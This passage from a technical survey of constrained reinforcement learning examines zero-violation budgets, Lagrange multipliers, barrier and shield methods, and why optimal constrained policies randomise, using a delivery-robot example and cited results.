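where γ_c is a separate discount factor that rises during training. The agent has no Lagrange multiplier. In each state it picks the action with the highest estimated reward among those with Q_S > 0, or the action with the highest Q_S if none qualifies. Manganaris and colleagues prove that the method converges to an optimal policy if states and actions are finite, every state has a permitted action and γ_c approaches 1.

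### What the minimum changes

Only the worst moment of a run counts, as with the robustness of an "always" formula. Manganaris and colleagues argue that this suits hard safety rules, which concern whether a run ever becomes unsafe. It also makes learning easier, because the critic classifies actions as safe or unsafe instead of predicting a long sum. They consider it a major advantage that the limit needs no tuning, since zero works for every task.

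But the constraint still averages over runs, so safe runs can offset unsafe ones. Suppose the margin is 1 while the rule holds and −1 when the robot breaks it. If a run breaks the rule with probability p, the expected minimum is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. This is positive whenever p is below one half, so a limit of zero allows violations in almost half of runs, even if the designer meant it as a prohibition. The delivery robot's shortcut has an expected minimum of 0.8, so ACQL would permit it on every delivery. To tolerate violations in only 5 per cent of runs, the designer would have to set ℓ = 0.9. With margins in metres or metres per second, the tolerance also depends on how far safe runs stay from the boundary.

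This version of the minimum carries the same information as a cost incurred once, on first entering "violated". It differs in meaning from costs that recur at every unsafe step.

When outcomes are random, the critic's target adds a further gap because it takes the minimum of the present margin and an average over the future. Suppose the margin is 0.2 now and 1 at the next step. After that, the robot breaks the rule with a margin of −1 in 30 per cent of runs, and in the rest the margin stays at 1. The expected minimum is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.16, which fails the constraint. But the critic's value at the next step is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so even with γ_c = 1 its value now is min(0.2, 0.4) = 0.2, which passes. The critic's value is never lower than the expected minimum, and the two are equal if the future is certain, but the convergence proof treats them as equal in general.

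In practice γ_c also stays below 1. Manganaris and colleagues start it at 0.80 and cap it at 0.98, because the safety critic did not learn accurately otherwise. With margins of 1 for safe states and −1 for violations, a violation that is certain to occur in n steps gives a value of 1 − 2γ_c^n. At the cap, this value is positive from n = 35 onwards, so the state counts as safe. This matters little if the agent can still turn back at the last moment, but an agent whose last chance to avoid the violation comes 40 steps earlier will miss that chance.

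### Results in simulation and on a robot arm

Manganaris and colleagues compared ACQL with two other methods on a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot called Ant. CRM-RS combines the counterfactual updates of Toro Icarte and colleagues with reward shaping and ends a run at the first violation. The logical options framework (LOF) learns a separate policy for each subgoal, with a penalty of 1,000 for each unsafe step. Each agent, and each of LOF's separate policies, trained for 5 million steps. The results are averages over five training runs, with 16 test episodes of 1,000 steps each. Each cell gives the percentage of successful episodes for ACQL, LOF and CRM-RS, in that order.

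| Task | Point mass | Quadcopter | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in sequence | 83.8 / 98.8 / 0 | 100 / 98.8 / 0 | 98.8 / 91.2 / 1.2 |
| Two goals in any order | 98.8 / 100 / 61.3 | 92.5 / 92.5 / 0 | 98.8 / 76.2 / 2.5 |
| One goal, with a forbidden region | 100 / 0 / 3.8 | 95.0 / 15.0 / 2.5 | 85.0 / 8.8 / 3.8 |
| Two goals, region forbidden until the first | 60.0 / 0 / 2.5 | 97.5 / 0 / 0 | 87.5 / 0 / 0 |
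| Endless loop, with a forbidden region | 62.5 / 0 / 0 | 82.5 / 0 / 0 | 77.5 / 0 / 0 |

ACQL clearly leads on all three tasks with a forbidden region. In the fourth task, the region stops being forbidden once the agent reaches the first goal, so this task requires the automaton's memory. The point mass's success rate on this task has a mean of 60 per cent and a standard deviation of 54.8, which is only possible if three training runs succeeded in every test episode and two in none.

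The success rate counts only runs in which the agent both reaches the goals and stays safe, so it doesn't show how often an agent broke the rule. CRM-RS mostly fails even without a forbidden region, which suggests that it mainly struggles to find the goals. Manganaris and colleagues left out standard safe-learning methods because these assume constraints that don't change during a task. But Quint and colleagues used a multiplier on product states, which can handle changing constraints, and the experiment doesn't show whether the minimum works better than such a multiplier.

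Removing hindsight replay cut ACQL's success rate from 91.5 to 12.9 per cent, averaged over all tasks except the loop. Replacing the minimum with a discounted sum of costs cut the success rate from 75.4 to 4.6 per cent on tasks with a forbidden region. The second comparison used a cost that recurs at every unsafe step and the best of four limits (0, 10, 40 and 60), again without a multiplier. It shows that a sum is a poor basis for ruling out individual actions in this algorithm. It doesn't test a cost that occurs only once, with which the critic would have been predicting a probability.

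In their last experiment, Manganaris and colleagues trained a policy in simulation for a UR5e, a robot arm with six joints, working in a storage cabinet. The arm had to reach three positions in order without touching the wall or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated test runs, with a mean reward of 908.4 out of a possible 1,000. Sixteen successes in a row are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 17 per cent. They then ran the policy successfully on the real arm, but don't report how many trials they ran. The ban on contact was the same throughout the task, so only the order of the goals required the automaton's memory.

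## Zero-violation budgets and the failure of Slater's condition

An operator who wants no violations will set the budget d to 0. Slater's condition then requires a policy with an expected cost below zero, which is impossible if the cost counts violations, because a count is never negative. The robot's detour meets a zero budget exactly, so the problem has a solution, but theorems that assume Slater's condition don't cover it.

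Small positive budgets come close to the same difficulty. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, measure the room to spare by the Slater constant ζ, the largest margin by which any policy meets the constraint. For a cost with budget d it is

ζ = d − min over π of J_C(π)

Since J_C is never negative, ζ is at most d. A budget of 0.001 leaves a margin of at most 0.001, and a zero budget leaves none.

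### Finite problems still have a multiplier

With d = 0, the Lagrangian of the robot that takes the shortcut with probability x is

L = 1 + x − 0.1λx = 1 + x(1 − 0.1λ)

The dual function is 2 − 0.1λ up to λ = 10 and 1 for larger λ. Its minimum equals the detour's reward, so the duality gap is zero, and every λ of 10 or more is optimal. When λ is above 10, only the detour maximizes the Lagrangian, so the robot doesn't alternate between routes as it did with a budget of 0.05.

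This holds for every finite CMDP in which some policy meets the zero budget, because a linear program that has an optimal solution also has an optimal dual solution, with or without Slater's condition. With a single rule, some deterministic policy is best for any fixed λ, and a finite CMDP has finitely many deterministic policies. Each one that breaks the rule gains a certain amount of reward per expected violation. Once λ exceeds the largest of these ratios, the penalty for breaking the rule outweighs the reward gained.

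A zero budget removes the upper bound on the multiplier λ. Theoretical bounds on λ divide a possible gain in reward by the slack, which is now zero, so the designer has no formula for a value that is certain to be large enough.

The threshold can be very high if violations are rare. If the shortcut leads into the corridor with probability p, its extra reward of 1 comes with an average of p violations, so the threshold is 1/p, which is 10 for p = 0.1 and 1,000 for p = 0.001. Rare violations also raise λ more slowly. If λ starts at 0 and rises by ηp in each round, it takes 1/(ηp²) rounds to reach the threshold. With η = 20, that is 5 rounds for p = 0.1 and 50,000 for p = 0.001.

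### Continuous choices may have none

Now suppose the robot can choose its speed a, anywhere from 0 to 1, as it passes the corridor. It earns a reward of a and breaks the rule with probability a². Only a = 0 meets a zero budget, for a reward of 0. The Lagrangian is

L = a − λa²

and for λ ≥ 1/2 the best response is a = 1/(2λ). At λ = 10 the robot drives at 0.05 and breaks the rule in 0.25 per cent of runs. At λ = 500 it still breaks the rule once in a million runs. The dual function, 1/(4λ), gets as close to zero as one likes but never reaches it. The duality gap is therefore zero although no optimal multiplier exists.

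The two examples differ in how quickly the best reward grows as the budget d increases from zero. In the two-route example, the best reward is 1 + 10d, and its slope of 10 is the smallest optimal multiplier at d = 0. In the speed example, the best reward is √d, which has infinite slope at d = 0, so no finite multiplier is optimal there.

A neural network can have this problem even with only two actions, because most stochastic policies give every action a positive probability. With the entropy bonus used earlier (τ = 0.1), the robot takes the shortcut with probability 1/(1 + exp(λ − 10)), which is 0.0045 per cent at λ = 20 and never exactly zero.

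### The multiplier only rises

The update of λ changes character at d = 0. It becomes

λ ← λ + η J_C(π)

and since J_C is never negative, λ can't fall. After any number of rounds it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all measured costs. The multiplier has become a count of past violations, whatever price the current policy needs.

Exploration keeps adding to this count. Suppose the robot has learned to take the detour but chooses a route at random on 2 per cent of deliveries. It then takes the shortcut on 1 per cent and breaks the rule on 0.1 per cent. With η = 20, λ rises by 0.02 per round on average, or by 1,000 over 50,000 rounds.

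A needlessly large λ does no harm to the choice between these two routes, but it harms other choices by multiplying the cost critic's errors. Suppose the building has a second safe route that earns 1.5, and the critic wrongly gives it a cost of 0.001. Once λ exceeds 500, the robot takes the detour instead.

Engineers have several remedies, each with a drawback. They can measure J_C without exploration, but this takes separate test runs and works only if the policy itself never breaks the rule. They can cap λ, but a cap of 20 is too low for a shortcut with p = 0.01, whose threshold is 100. The quadratic term (μ/2)λ² lets λ decay, but with μ = 0.0001 the robot would take the shortcut on 1 per cent of deliveries. A PID controller helps little because its integral term also only grows.

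The simplest remedy is a tiny positive budget, but this makes the robot alternate between the two routes again. With d = 0.001 and no exploration, a robot that finds the best policy in each round takes the detour for about 99 rounds and then takes the shortcut on every delivery for one round.

### Sample sizes and the Slater margin

A learner that estimates costs from data can't know exactly whether its policy is within the budget. Vaswani and colleagues distinguish two standards. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy may exceed the budget by ε. Under strict feasibility, it must meet the budget. In both cases its reward must be within ε of the best. They assume a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the program asks about. With S states and A actions, and without logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed is of order

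relaxed: SA / ((1−γ)³ ε²)

strict: SA / ((1−γ)⁵ ζ² ε²)

The relaxed bound is the same as for a problem without constraints. Halving ζ quadruples the strict bound, which for γ = 0.99 and ζ = 0.05 is 4 million times the relaxed one, ignoring constants. Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. The growth occurs because, when the margin is small, a slight error in the estimated cost can make the best policy seem to violate the constraint. An error of only ε(1−γ)ζ can reduce the reward by ε.

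The algorithm solves the estimated problem with a tighter cost limit, so that estimation errors don't push the true cost over the budget. The tightening has to be less than ζ/2, where ζ is the Slater constant. The cap on the multiplier grows as 1/ζ, and the number of rounds grows as 1/ζ⁴. If ζ is unknown, the algorithm can estimate it using a number of samples that grows as 1/ζ². At ζ = 0 no tightening is possible, and the other three quantities become infinite. The algorithm returns a mixture policy, so even the strict guarantee holds only on average over the random draw of a policy from the mixture.

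Later work extends these results without removing the dependence on ζ. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) replaces discounted sums with long-run averages. The number of samples needed for strict feasibility again grows as 1/ζ², and the tightening is εζ/32. A generative model allows sampling from any state, but a robot in a real building can only act from its current state or start again. Liu (2023) calls this online access in *Primal-Dual Algorithms for Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. For online access, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives a bound for strict feasibility of order SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), where H is the length of an episode.

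*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines the margin ζ as the smallest slack among the constraints, under the policy that makes this smallest slack as large as possible. A single rule with a budget of zero therefore makes ζ zero for the whole set, even if the other 199 rules have generous budgets.

None of this proves that a zero budget is impossible to learn. The lower bound applies to problems with a positive margin and costs of any size, and a learner can still settle for relaxed feasibility. The algorithm for relaxed feasibility loosens the limit slightly, which creates the missing slack, so its bound doesn't depend on ζ. The operator then gets a violation rate of at most ε instead of zero, and lowering ε from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent takes a hundred times as many samples.

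### What "zero constraint violation" means

Papers on strict feasibility often promise "zero constraint violation". In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2023), this means that the policy's expected cost is within the budget or, more generally, that the policy satisfies a constraint on a function of its occupancy measure. But to someone who has written a rule, the phrase sounds like a promise that the agent never breaks it. The paper encourages that reading by mentioning power systems and autonomous vehicles, where violations could be catastrophic.

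Suppose the robot has a budget of 0.05, and the algorithm tightens it to 0.04 to allow for errors. The robot then takes the shortcut on 40 per cent of deliveries and carries a parcel into the wet corridor on 4 per cent. In these papers, this counts as zero constraint violation. The term suits the queueing system on which Bai and colleagues test their algorithm, because the constraint there is on an average.

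Their method can't be applied directly to a budget of zero. It tightens the constraint by an amount κ that must be smaller than the slack, and tightening J_C ≤ 0 gives J_C ≤ −κ, which no count of violations can satisfy. Their general model allows negative costs, since the signal at each step lies between −1 and 1, so a designer could subtract 0.01 from the robot's cost for each delivery. The budget would still be zero and some policy would now have slack, but the constraint would allow violations on up to 1 per cent of deliveries.

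### Removing unsafe actions

A non-negative cost has an expectation of zero only if it is zero with probability 1. A zero budget therefore has the advantage that, unlike a positive budget, it doesn't leave open how violations may be distributed over runs. Its meaning is the same whether the designer assigns a cost to the first violation, every visit or every step. Discounting doesn't change the meaning either, because even a distant violation adds a positive amount.

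The learner therefore needs to know only whether an action can lead to a violation, not how often. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, separate this question from reward by means of a barrier function. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) gives its Bellman equation, in which D indicates damage:

B(s,a) = E[ I(D) + max over a′ of B(s′,a′) ]

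Here I(D) is 0 for a step without damage and −∞ for a step with damage. An average is −∞ if it includes −∞ with any positive probability. So B(s,a) is 0 if the agent can be sure of staying safe forever after taking a in s, and −∞ otherwise. With an automaton, s is the product state, and "damage" means entering the "violated" state.

The program learns B from observed violations. After the robot first drifts into the corridor with a parcel, the program marks the shortcut in "carrying" with −∞, and the robot never chooses it there again. If every action in a state is marked this way, the program also marks the actions that can lead to that state. A multiplier would have raised the penalty for violations in general after the same drift, whereas the barrier records which action caused it. Castellano and colleagues add the barrier to existing algorithms such as Q-learning.

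The robot has to break the rule once to learn that the shortcut is unsafe, which takes ten trips on average if p = 0.1. Counterfactual updates from empty trips could let it learn this without breaking the rule. But marks are permanent, so a single false reading from the corridor sensor can permanently exclude a safe action. With an expected cost, one false reading among thousands of correct ones would have little effect.

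The minimal allowance k(s,a), which Castellano and colleagues use to cap damage in every run, answers the same question at a cap of zero: the agent may take an action exactly if k(s,a) = 0. They also give the number of samples that a generative model must supply to compute it. If every possible transition has a probability of at least μ, it is enough to sample each state-action pair

N ≥ (1/μ) · log(2S²A/δ)

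times, where δ is the accepted chance of missing a transition. For the robot's 120 product states, four actions, μ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 147 samples per pair. Neither ε nor the discount factor appears, because the program only has to detect each possible transition once. With μ = 0.0001, however, it needs about 146,500 samples per pair.

If the designer already knows which transitions are possible, safety requires no learning. A program called a shield can start from "violated" and work backwards, marking every action that can lead to a marked state and every state in which all actions are marked. It then blocks the marked actions from the start of training. The shield succeeds where the filter of Quint and colleagues would fail, because it accounts for the drift as well as the automaton.

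The safety levels of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues lead to the same result. With a budget of zero, the level starts at 0, and the levels of the possible next states must average 0 without being negative, so they are all 0. The agent may therefore only take actions that let it avoid a violation with certainty. However, their method approximates the smallest achievable probability of a violation from above. With a zero budget, even an upper bound of one in a billion makes a safe starting state look infeasible, so the backward search is the better tool in this case.

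### The remaining budget as part of the state

Some methods handle positive caps on a run's total cost and include zero as the limiting case. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z to the state:

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t) / γ_c, with z_0 = d

where γ_c is the discount factor for cost. As long as z is at least zero, the agent receives the ordinary task signal. Once z is negative, it receives a penalty n at every step instead. Any standard algorithm can then learn the policy. With an infinite penalty, a policy whose expected penalty is finite keeps to the budget with probability 1. With a finite n, the solution only approaches this as n grows.

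At d = 0 the new variable adds little, because it is zero until the first violation and negative afterwards, and the automaton state already records whether a violation has occurred. The method then reduces to a fixed penalty for each step after the first violation, and the designer again has to choose a large enough penalty without knowing how rare violations are. The published implementation also divides costs by d to keep z between 0 and 1, and this division is undefined at d = 0.

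Sootla and colleagues tested only positive budgets, which ranged from 10 to 40 in their main experiments on simulated pendulums, a robot arm and Safety Gym. On the pendulum swing-up task, all of their agents' test runs stayed within the budget, while agents with a multiplier exceeded it in some runs. In Safety Gym, a few of their agents' runs still exceeded it. They evaluated each policy on 100 test runs, which can't establish safety with probability 1.

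When they raised n from 0 to 100 on the double pendulum, fewer runs exceeded the budget, but at 10,000 and 100,000 the number of outliers rose. They attribute this to numerical problems, since the task cost per step lies between 0 and 1. A multiplier that keeps rising could cause the same problems. Agents with an average constraint also favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others, even though the environment was deterministic, so a budget can be met on average while runs from some positions have almost no protection.

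*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) requires the running total of costs to stay within the budget B at every step, with probability 1. This differs from a cap on the final total only if costs can be negative. For example, a car with a 50-litre tank that burns 60 litres and then takes on 20 has a final total of 40, which is within budget, but it would have run out of fuel before refuelling. Counts of violations never decrease, so the two constraints are equivalent for automaton-defined costs.

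Their method starts from the first state with a total of zero and lists every pair of state and running total that the agent can reach by permitted actions. An action is permitted if none of its possible costs would take the total above B. Ordinary reinforcement learning on these pairs then solves the problem, and some deterministic policy is always optimal. The list can include dead ends. If a narrow passage is dry but every way out of it risks the corridor, the list includes the passage, which gets a value of −∞ only during the later search for the best policy.

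Such constraints differ from expected budgets in two ways. First, the best reward can jump when B changes slightly. If the robot makes one delivery and a wet parcel costs 1, it may take the shortcut with B = 1 but must take the detour with B = 0.99. Second, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. McMahan and Zhu show this with the knapsack problem. At each step the agent takes or leaves an item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost. The problem is hard because unequal costs can add up to many different totals. If every violation costs 1, only B + 1 totals are permitted, which means only one when the budget is zero.

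The methods differ in what the designer has to supply and in whether the agent may break the rule while it learns:

| Method | What it must know | Violations during learning |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier (Castellano and colleagues) | a reliable signal for each violation | needed to discover unsafe actions |
| Minimal allowance (Castellano and colleagues) | a generative model and a lower bound μ | only in the simulator |
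| Backward search | every transition that is possible | none |
| Remaining budget (Sootla and colleagues) | the cost signal and a suitable penalty n | possible |
| Anytime constraint (McMahan and Zhu) | every cost that an action can have | possible in dead ends |

### When zero is unattainable

All these methods treat any possible violation as unacceptable, however unlikely. If a model describes wheel slip with a normal distribution, the robot can end up anywhere after any move, including in the corridor. Every action is then unsafe, so no policy meets a zero budget. The backward search detects this immediately. With a multiplier, λ keeps rising, but it also does so when exploration is the only source of violations, so the rise doesn't show that the budget is impossible to meet.

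The operator can then set d above the smallest achievable probability of a violation, or replace the budget with a priority ordering that minimizes violations before counting any reward. The engineer can also make zero attainable again by leaving very unlikely transitions out of the model, but this means tolerating the risk of those transitions. If the engineer ignores every transition with a probability below one in a million, the risk from each ignored transition can add up to one in a thousand over a run of 1,000 steps.

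## Why optimal policies randomise, and what compliance then means

If a zero budget is infeasible or gives up too much reward, the operator has to accept a positive one, and the best policy then usually randomises. With a budget of 0.05, for example, the delivery robot takes the shortcut on half of its deliveries, chosen at random. Someone who forbids a robot to carry parcels into a wet corridor probably doesn't expect it to decide the matter at random.

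### How much chance a budget requires

Suppose 50 per cent of the parcels go to desk A, 30 per cent to desk B and 20 per cent to desk C. The budget is 0.04 violations per delivery, so the robot may take the shortcut on 40 per cent of deliveries. No fixed choice of desks adds up to this share. Taking the shortcut only for B gives 30 per cent, and taking it for both B and C gives 50. The robot can reach 40 per cent by always taking the shortcut for B and taking it for C with probability one half. It then earns 1.4 per delivery, compared with 1.3 for the best deterministic policy.

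The robot needs to randomise at only one desk because it has only one budget. In the linear program, the occupancy measure must satisfy |S| balance equations, one per state, and K budget constraints. A solvable linear program with |S| + K constraints has an optimal solution with at most |S| + K non-zero entries. Every state the agent visits needs one entry for the action it takes there, which leaves at most K entries for additional actions. If the policy doesn't use up a budget, that budget's slack variable takes one of these K entries, so only binding budgets lead to randomisation.

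*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that an agent with K constraints on long-run averages never has to randomise in more than K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* gives the corresponding result for discounted sums. A robot with 200 rules and a separate budget for each therefore has to randomise in at most 200 of its product states, no matter how many it has.

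This bound limits the number of states in which the policy randomises, but not how often it randomises in them. The robot tosses its coin every time a parcel for desk C arrives, so it may keep tossing forever. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that there is also an optimal policy that stops randomising after a certain step and from then on always takes the same action in each state.

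Policies trained with an entropy bonus randomise in every state, so only a small part of their randomness comes from the budget.

### One draw per run or one per decision

The robot can toss the coin at the start of a run instead of at the fork, then follow one deterministic policy throughout. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) shows, for a class of problems with long-run averages, that such a mixture needs at most r + 1 deterministic policies, where r is the number of independent binding constraints, so two policies are enough when there is one budget.

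The two methods can have the same expected cost but different distributions of violations. Suppose a shift has 100 deliveries and a budget of 5 expected violations. A robot that tosses a coin before each delivery has at least one violation on 99 per cent of shifts, but ten or more on only 3 per cent. A robot that tosses one coin per shift has no violations on half of its shifts and ten or more on 27 per cent.

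In some problems, an agent can reach the optimum only by making a random draw at the start. In others, the draw can also come later. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) gives examples of both kinds. In one from the November 2025 version, an agent has to stay safe with a probability of 90 per cent, and its risky action is unsafe 40 per cent of the time. It takes this action with probability 1/4, so its probability of being unsafe is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, the most allowed. The agent makes this choice only once, so the timing of the draw doesn't matter.

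In the 2026 revision, the agent can stay where it is indefinitely. If it leaves, it reaches either its target or an unsafe state, with equal probability. It must again be safe in 90 per cent of runs, so it may leave in at most 20 per cent of them. A stationary policy can't leave in only 20 per cent of runs. If it leaves with any fixed positive probability at each step, the agent will eventually leave, and half of all runs become unsafe. If that probability is zero, the agent never reaches the target. A mixture solves the problem by staying forever in 80 per cent of runs and leaving at once in the other 20 per cent.

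Discounting hides the difficulty. With a discount factor of 0.99, this mixture has an occupancy measure of 0.8 × 100 = 80 for staying and 0.2 for leaving. Dividing the entry for leaving by the sum of both, as in the linear program, gives a stationary policy that leaves with a probability of about 0.25 per cent at each step. This policy has the same discounted reward and cost as the mixture, so it meets a discounted budget of 0.1. But in an endless run it leaves after about 400 steps on average, and half of its runs break the rule. Without discounting, the entry for staying is infinite and the division no longer gives a usable policy.

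Wagner and colleagues list which types of policy are always sufficient for an optimal solution, with a single constraint in each constrained problem:

| Problem | Deterministic, stationary | Random, stationary | Mixture of deterministic stationary policies | Mixture of random stationary policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Discounted reward and cost | no | yes | yes | yes |
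| Reach one set, and another with a minimum probability | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Long-run average reward and cost | no | no | yes | yes |
| Reach one set, and avoid another with a minimum probability | no | no | yes | yes |
| Visit one set infinitely often, and another with a minimum probability | no | no | with one extra bit of memory | yes |

The agent can't leave the sets in the third and fifth rows once it enters them. The rows differ in the effect of waiting forever, which keeps the agent out of either set. In the third row the agent gains nothing by waiting, but in the fifth it satisfies the constraint by avoiding the unsafe set. A prohibition has the same structure as the fifth row, so a stationary policy may be insufficient for an undiscounted limit on the probability of a violation, even on product states.

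### A policy with three modes

*Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) uses policies that combine randomisation with memory. The objective φ and the constraint ψ are both co-safe formulas, such as "visit A and then B", which means that every run that satisfies one does so after finitely many steps. The paper's "safety constraint" therefore requires an event to occur, such as a drone's return to its base. The agent maximises the probability of satisfying φ while keeping the probability of satisfying ψ at or above a threshold τ.

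In their example, the agent should reach a goal, and it must visit a checkpoint with a probability of at least 0.9. It begins at one of two places with equal probability:

- From the first place, action u leads to the goal, where the agent stays forever. Action v reaches a checkpoint with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. After a visit to the checkpoint, the agent returns to its starting place.
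- From the second place, u leads to the goal and v leads to a checkpoint that the agent can't leave.

An optimal policy repeats v at the first place until it has visited the checkpoint, and then takes u. These runs satisfy both formulas. At the second place it takes u with probability 0.2 and v with probability 0.8. The totals are

Pr(goal) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

Pr(checkpoint) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

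No policy can do better. A run from the second place satisfies only one formula, so the two probabilities add up to at most 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If the checkpoint formula must hold with probability 0.9, the goal formula can hold with probability at most 0.6.

If the agent can't randomise, it has to take v at the second place, and its probability of reaching the goal falls to 0.5. If it has no memory, it can't tell at the first place whether it has already visited the checkpoint, so it may leave too early. The loss from lacking memory can be very small. A memoryless agent that takes u with probability 0.001 per attempt visits the checkpoint first in 99 per cent of runs from that place, and can reach the goal with a total probability of 0.595. But it needs about 1,000 attempts per run, whereas the agent with memory needs about ten.

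Two automata, one for each formula, supply the memory. On the product of the environment and both automata, Xuan and Wang prove that some stationary policy is optimal and can have three modes. While neither formula holds, the agent follows a mixed policy, which balances the probabilities of φ and ψ and may randomise. Once ψ holds, it switches to an optimistic policy that only maximises the probability of φ. If φ holds first, it switches to a pessimistic policy that only maximises the probability of ψ. Switching has no disadvantage, because later actions cannot undo a co-safe formula that already holds. The linear program therefore only has to find the mixed policy, and the other two come from ordinary planning.

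Xuan and Wang tested this on a 4-by-5 grid, with "A, then B" as the objective and "C" as the constraint. On the way to B or C, the agent could slip into barriers that end all progress, so no policy could reach C with a probability above 0.64. The mixed policy randomised only in the cell marked A, which agrees with the bound of one random state for one constraint. Raising τ changed the probabilities in that cell but no other actions.

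### The price of deterministic policies

Engineers often have good reasons to avoid randomised policies. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen et al., 2019) notes that random behaviour is hard to reproduce and therefore hard to debug. It adds that such behaviour is unpopular in medicine and unsuitable for product design, where all units should have the same design.

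The reward an agent loses when it can't randomise depends on how finely it can divide its budget. The robot loses 0.5 in the example with a single fork, but only 0.1 with three desks.

Ruling out randomisation also makes computation harder. A robot that can randomise can add desks until the next one would exceed the budget, and then randomise for that desk. A robot that can't has to find the set of desks whose shares come closest to the budget. Deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete. Delgrange and colleagues use it to prove that finding a suitable deterministic stationary policy is NP-complete even with two objectives. Their test problems often had more than 10^10,000 such policies. They formulated the search as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and could approximate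 the best trade-offs for models with tens of thousands of states.

McMahan allows deterministic policies that depend on history and accepts a nearly optimal one. His method adds to the state a demand, the expected reward that the agent still has to earn. At each step the agent chooses an action and a new demand for every possible next state, so that the immediate reward plus the average of the new demands is at least the current demand. The method minimises cost over these choices. Rounding the demands keeps their number manageable. The resulting policy loses a little reward but never exceeds the budget, and the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the required accuracy.

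The method works for a budget on expected cost and for limits that must hold with probability 1. It doesn't extend to several budgets or to general chance constraints. Even finding a deterministic policy that meets those limits is NP-hard, so a designer with 200 separate budgets can't expect an efficient method that works in every case. The method does handle a limit on the probability of breaking a single rule, because an automaton turns that probability into an expected cost.

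A policy can sometimes use memory instead of randomisation. For example, a robot that alternates between its two routes takes the shortcut on exactly half of its deliveries. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that a round-robin policy of this kind is optimal for long-run averages with one constraint. Delgrange and colleagues give an example with two targets in which a deterministic stationary policy can reach each target with probability 0.7, while a deterministic policy that remembers whether it has visited a certain state reaches them with probabilities 1 and 0.8. In general, though, a deterministic policy may need an arbitrarily large memory.

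If a constraint must hold with probability 1, randomising doesn't help. A mixture of policies satisfies such a constraint only if every policy in it does, so the agent can follow the one with the highest reward. Wagner and colleagues proved in their November 2025 version that deterministic policies are optimal in this case, as McMahan and Zhu had done for anytime constraints. Finding an optimal policy can still be hard, and with anytime constraints and unequal costs it is hard even for one state and two actions. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) reports similarly that when an agent's resources are limited, some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal but finding it is NP-hard.

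### Compliance on average

Suppose the robot can also drive straight through the wet corridor, which earns 13 and always breaks the rule. Compared with the detour, this gains 12 in reward per violation, whereas the shortcut gains 1 for 0.1 violations, or 10 per violation. With a budget of 0.05, the linear program's solution therefore no longer uses the shortcut. The robot takes the detour on 95 per cent of deliveries and drives through the corridor on the other 5 per cent, which raises its reward from 1.5 to 1.6. This mixture meets the budget exactly, even though it assigns one run in twenty to a policy that is certain to break the rule.

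One can defend this as compliance because the operator chose a tolerance of 5 per cent and the robot keeps to it. Xuan and Wang argue that many safety-critical applications naturally call for a limit on risk rather than safety in every run, and that efficient surveillance may justify the loss of some drones. The operator had also accepted chance even without a randomised policy, since the drift on the shortcut is random. A customer whose parcel has a 5 per cent chance of getting wet is no worse off if that chance comes from a random number generator instead of a slippery floor.

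Randomising can also spread risk more fairly. The best deterministic policy for three desks takes the shortcut for every parcel to desk B, so all the wet parcels arrive there. The policy that randomises in one state exposes B and C to the risk, but never A. If the robot took the shortcut on 40 per cent of deliveries to each desk, it would earn the same reward and every parcel would have a 4 per cent risk of getting wet. This policy randomises in three states, so a solver that minimises randomisation won't return it unless the designer gives each desk its own budget.

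However, the rule is worded with "whenever", and its formula is true or false of each run. A run in which the robot drives through the corridor violates the rule, and the customer who receives the wet parcel is not helped by the nineteen that arrive dry. Protection can also be unequal in ways that the average does not show. In Xuan and Wang's example, the agent visits the checkpoint in 90 per cent of runs overall, but in only 80 per cent of those that start from the second place.

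An operator who accepts one wet parcel in twenty is probably thinking of accidents, in which the robot tries to stay out of the water and sometimes slips. Expected cost doesn't distinguish an accident from a planned violation. A mixture makes the plan explicit, because the program draws a policy before the robot moves and sometimes draws the one that will break the rule. An operator who saw that result would presumably stop the robot.

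The defence is convincing when runs are interchangeable and the same party bears all the losses, as when a company moves its own parcels. It is much weaker when each run affects a different person, or when the constraint is meant to forbid an act rather than make it rare. Banning randomisation wouldn't help, because the robot that alternates between routes also exposes every second customer to twice the stated risk.

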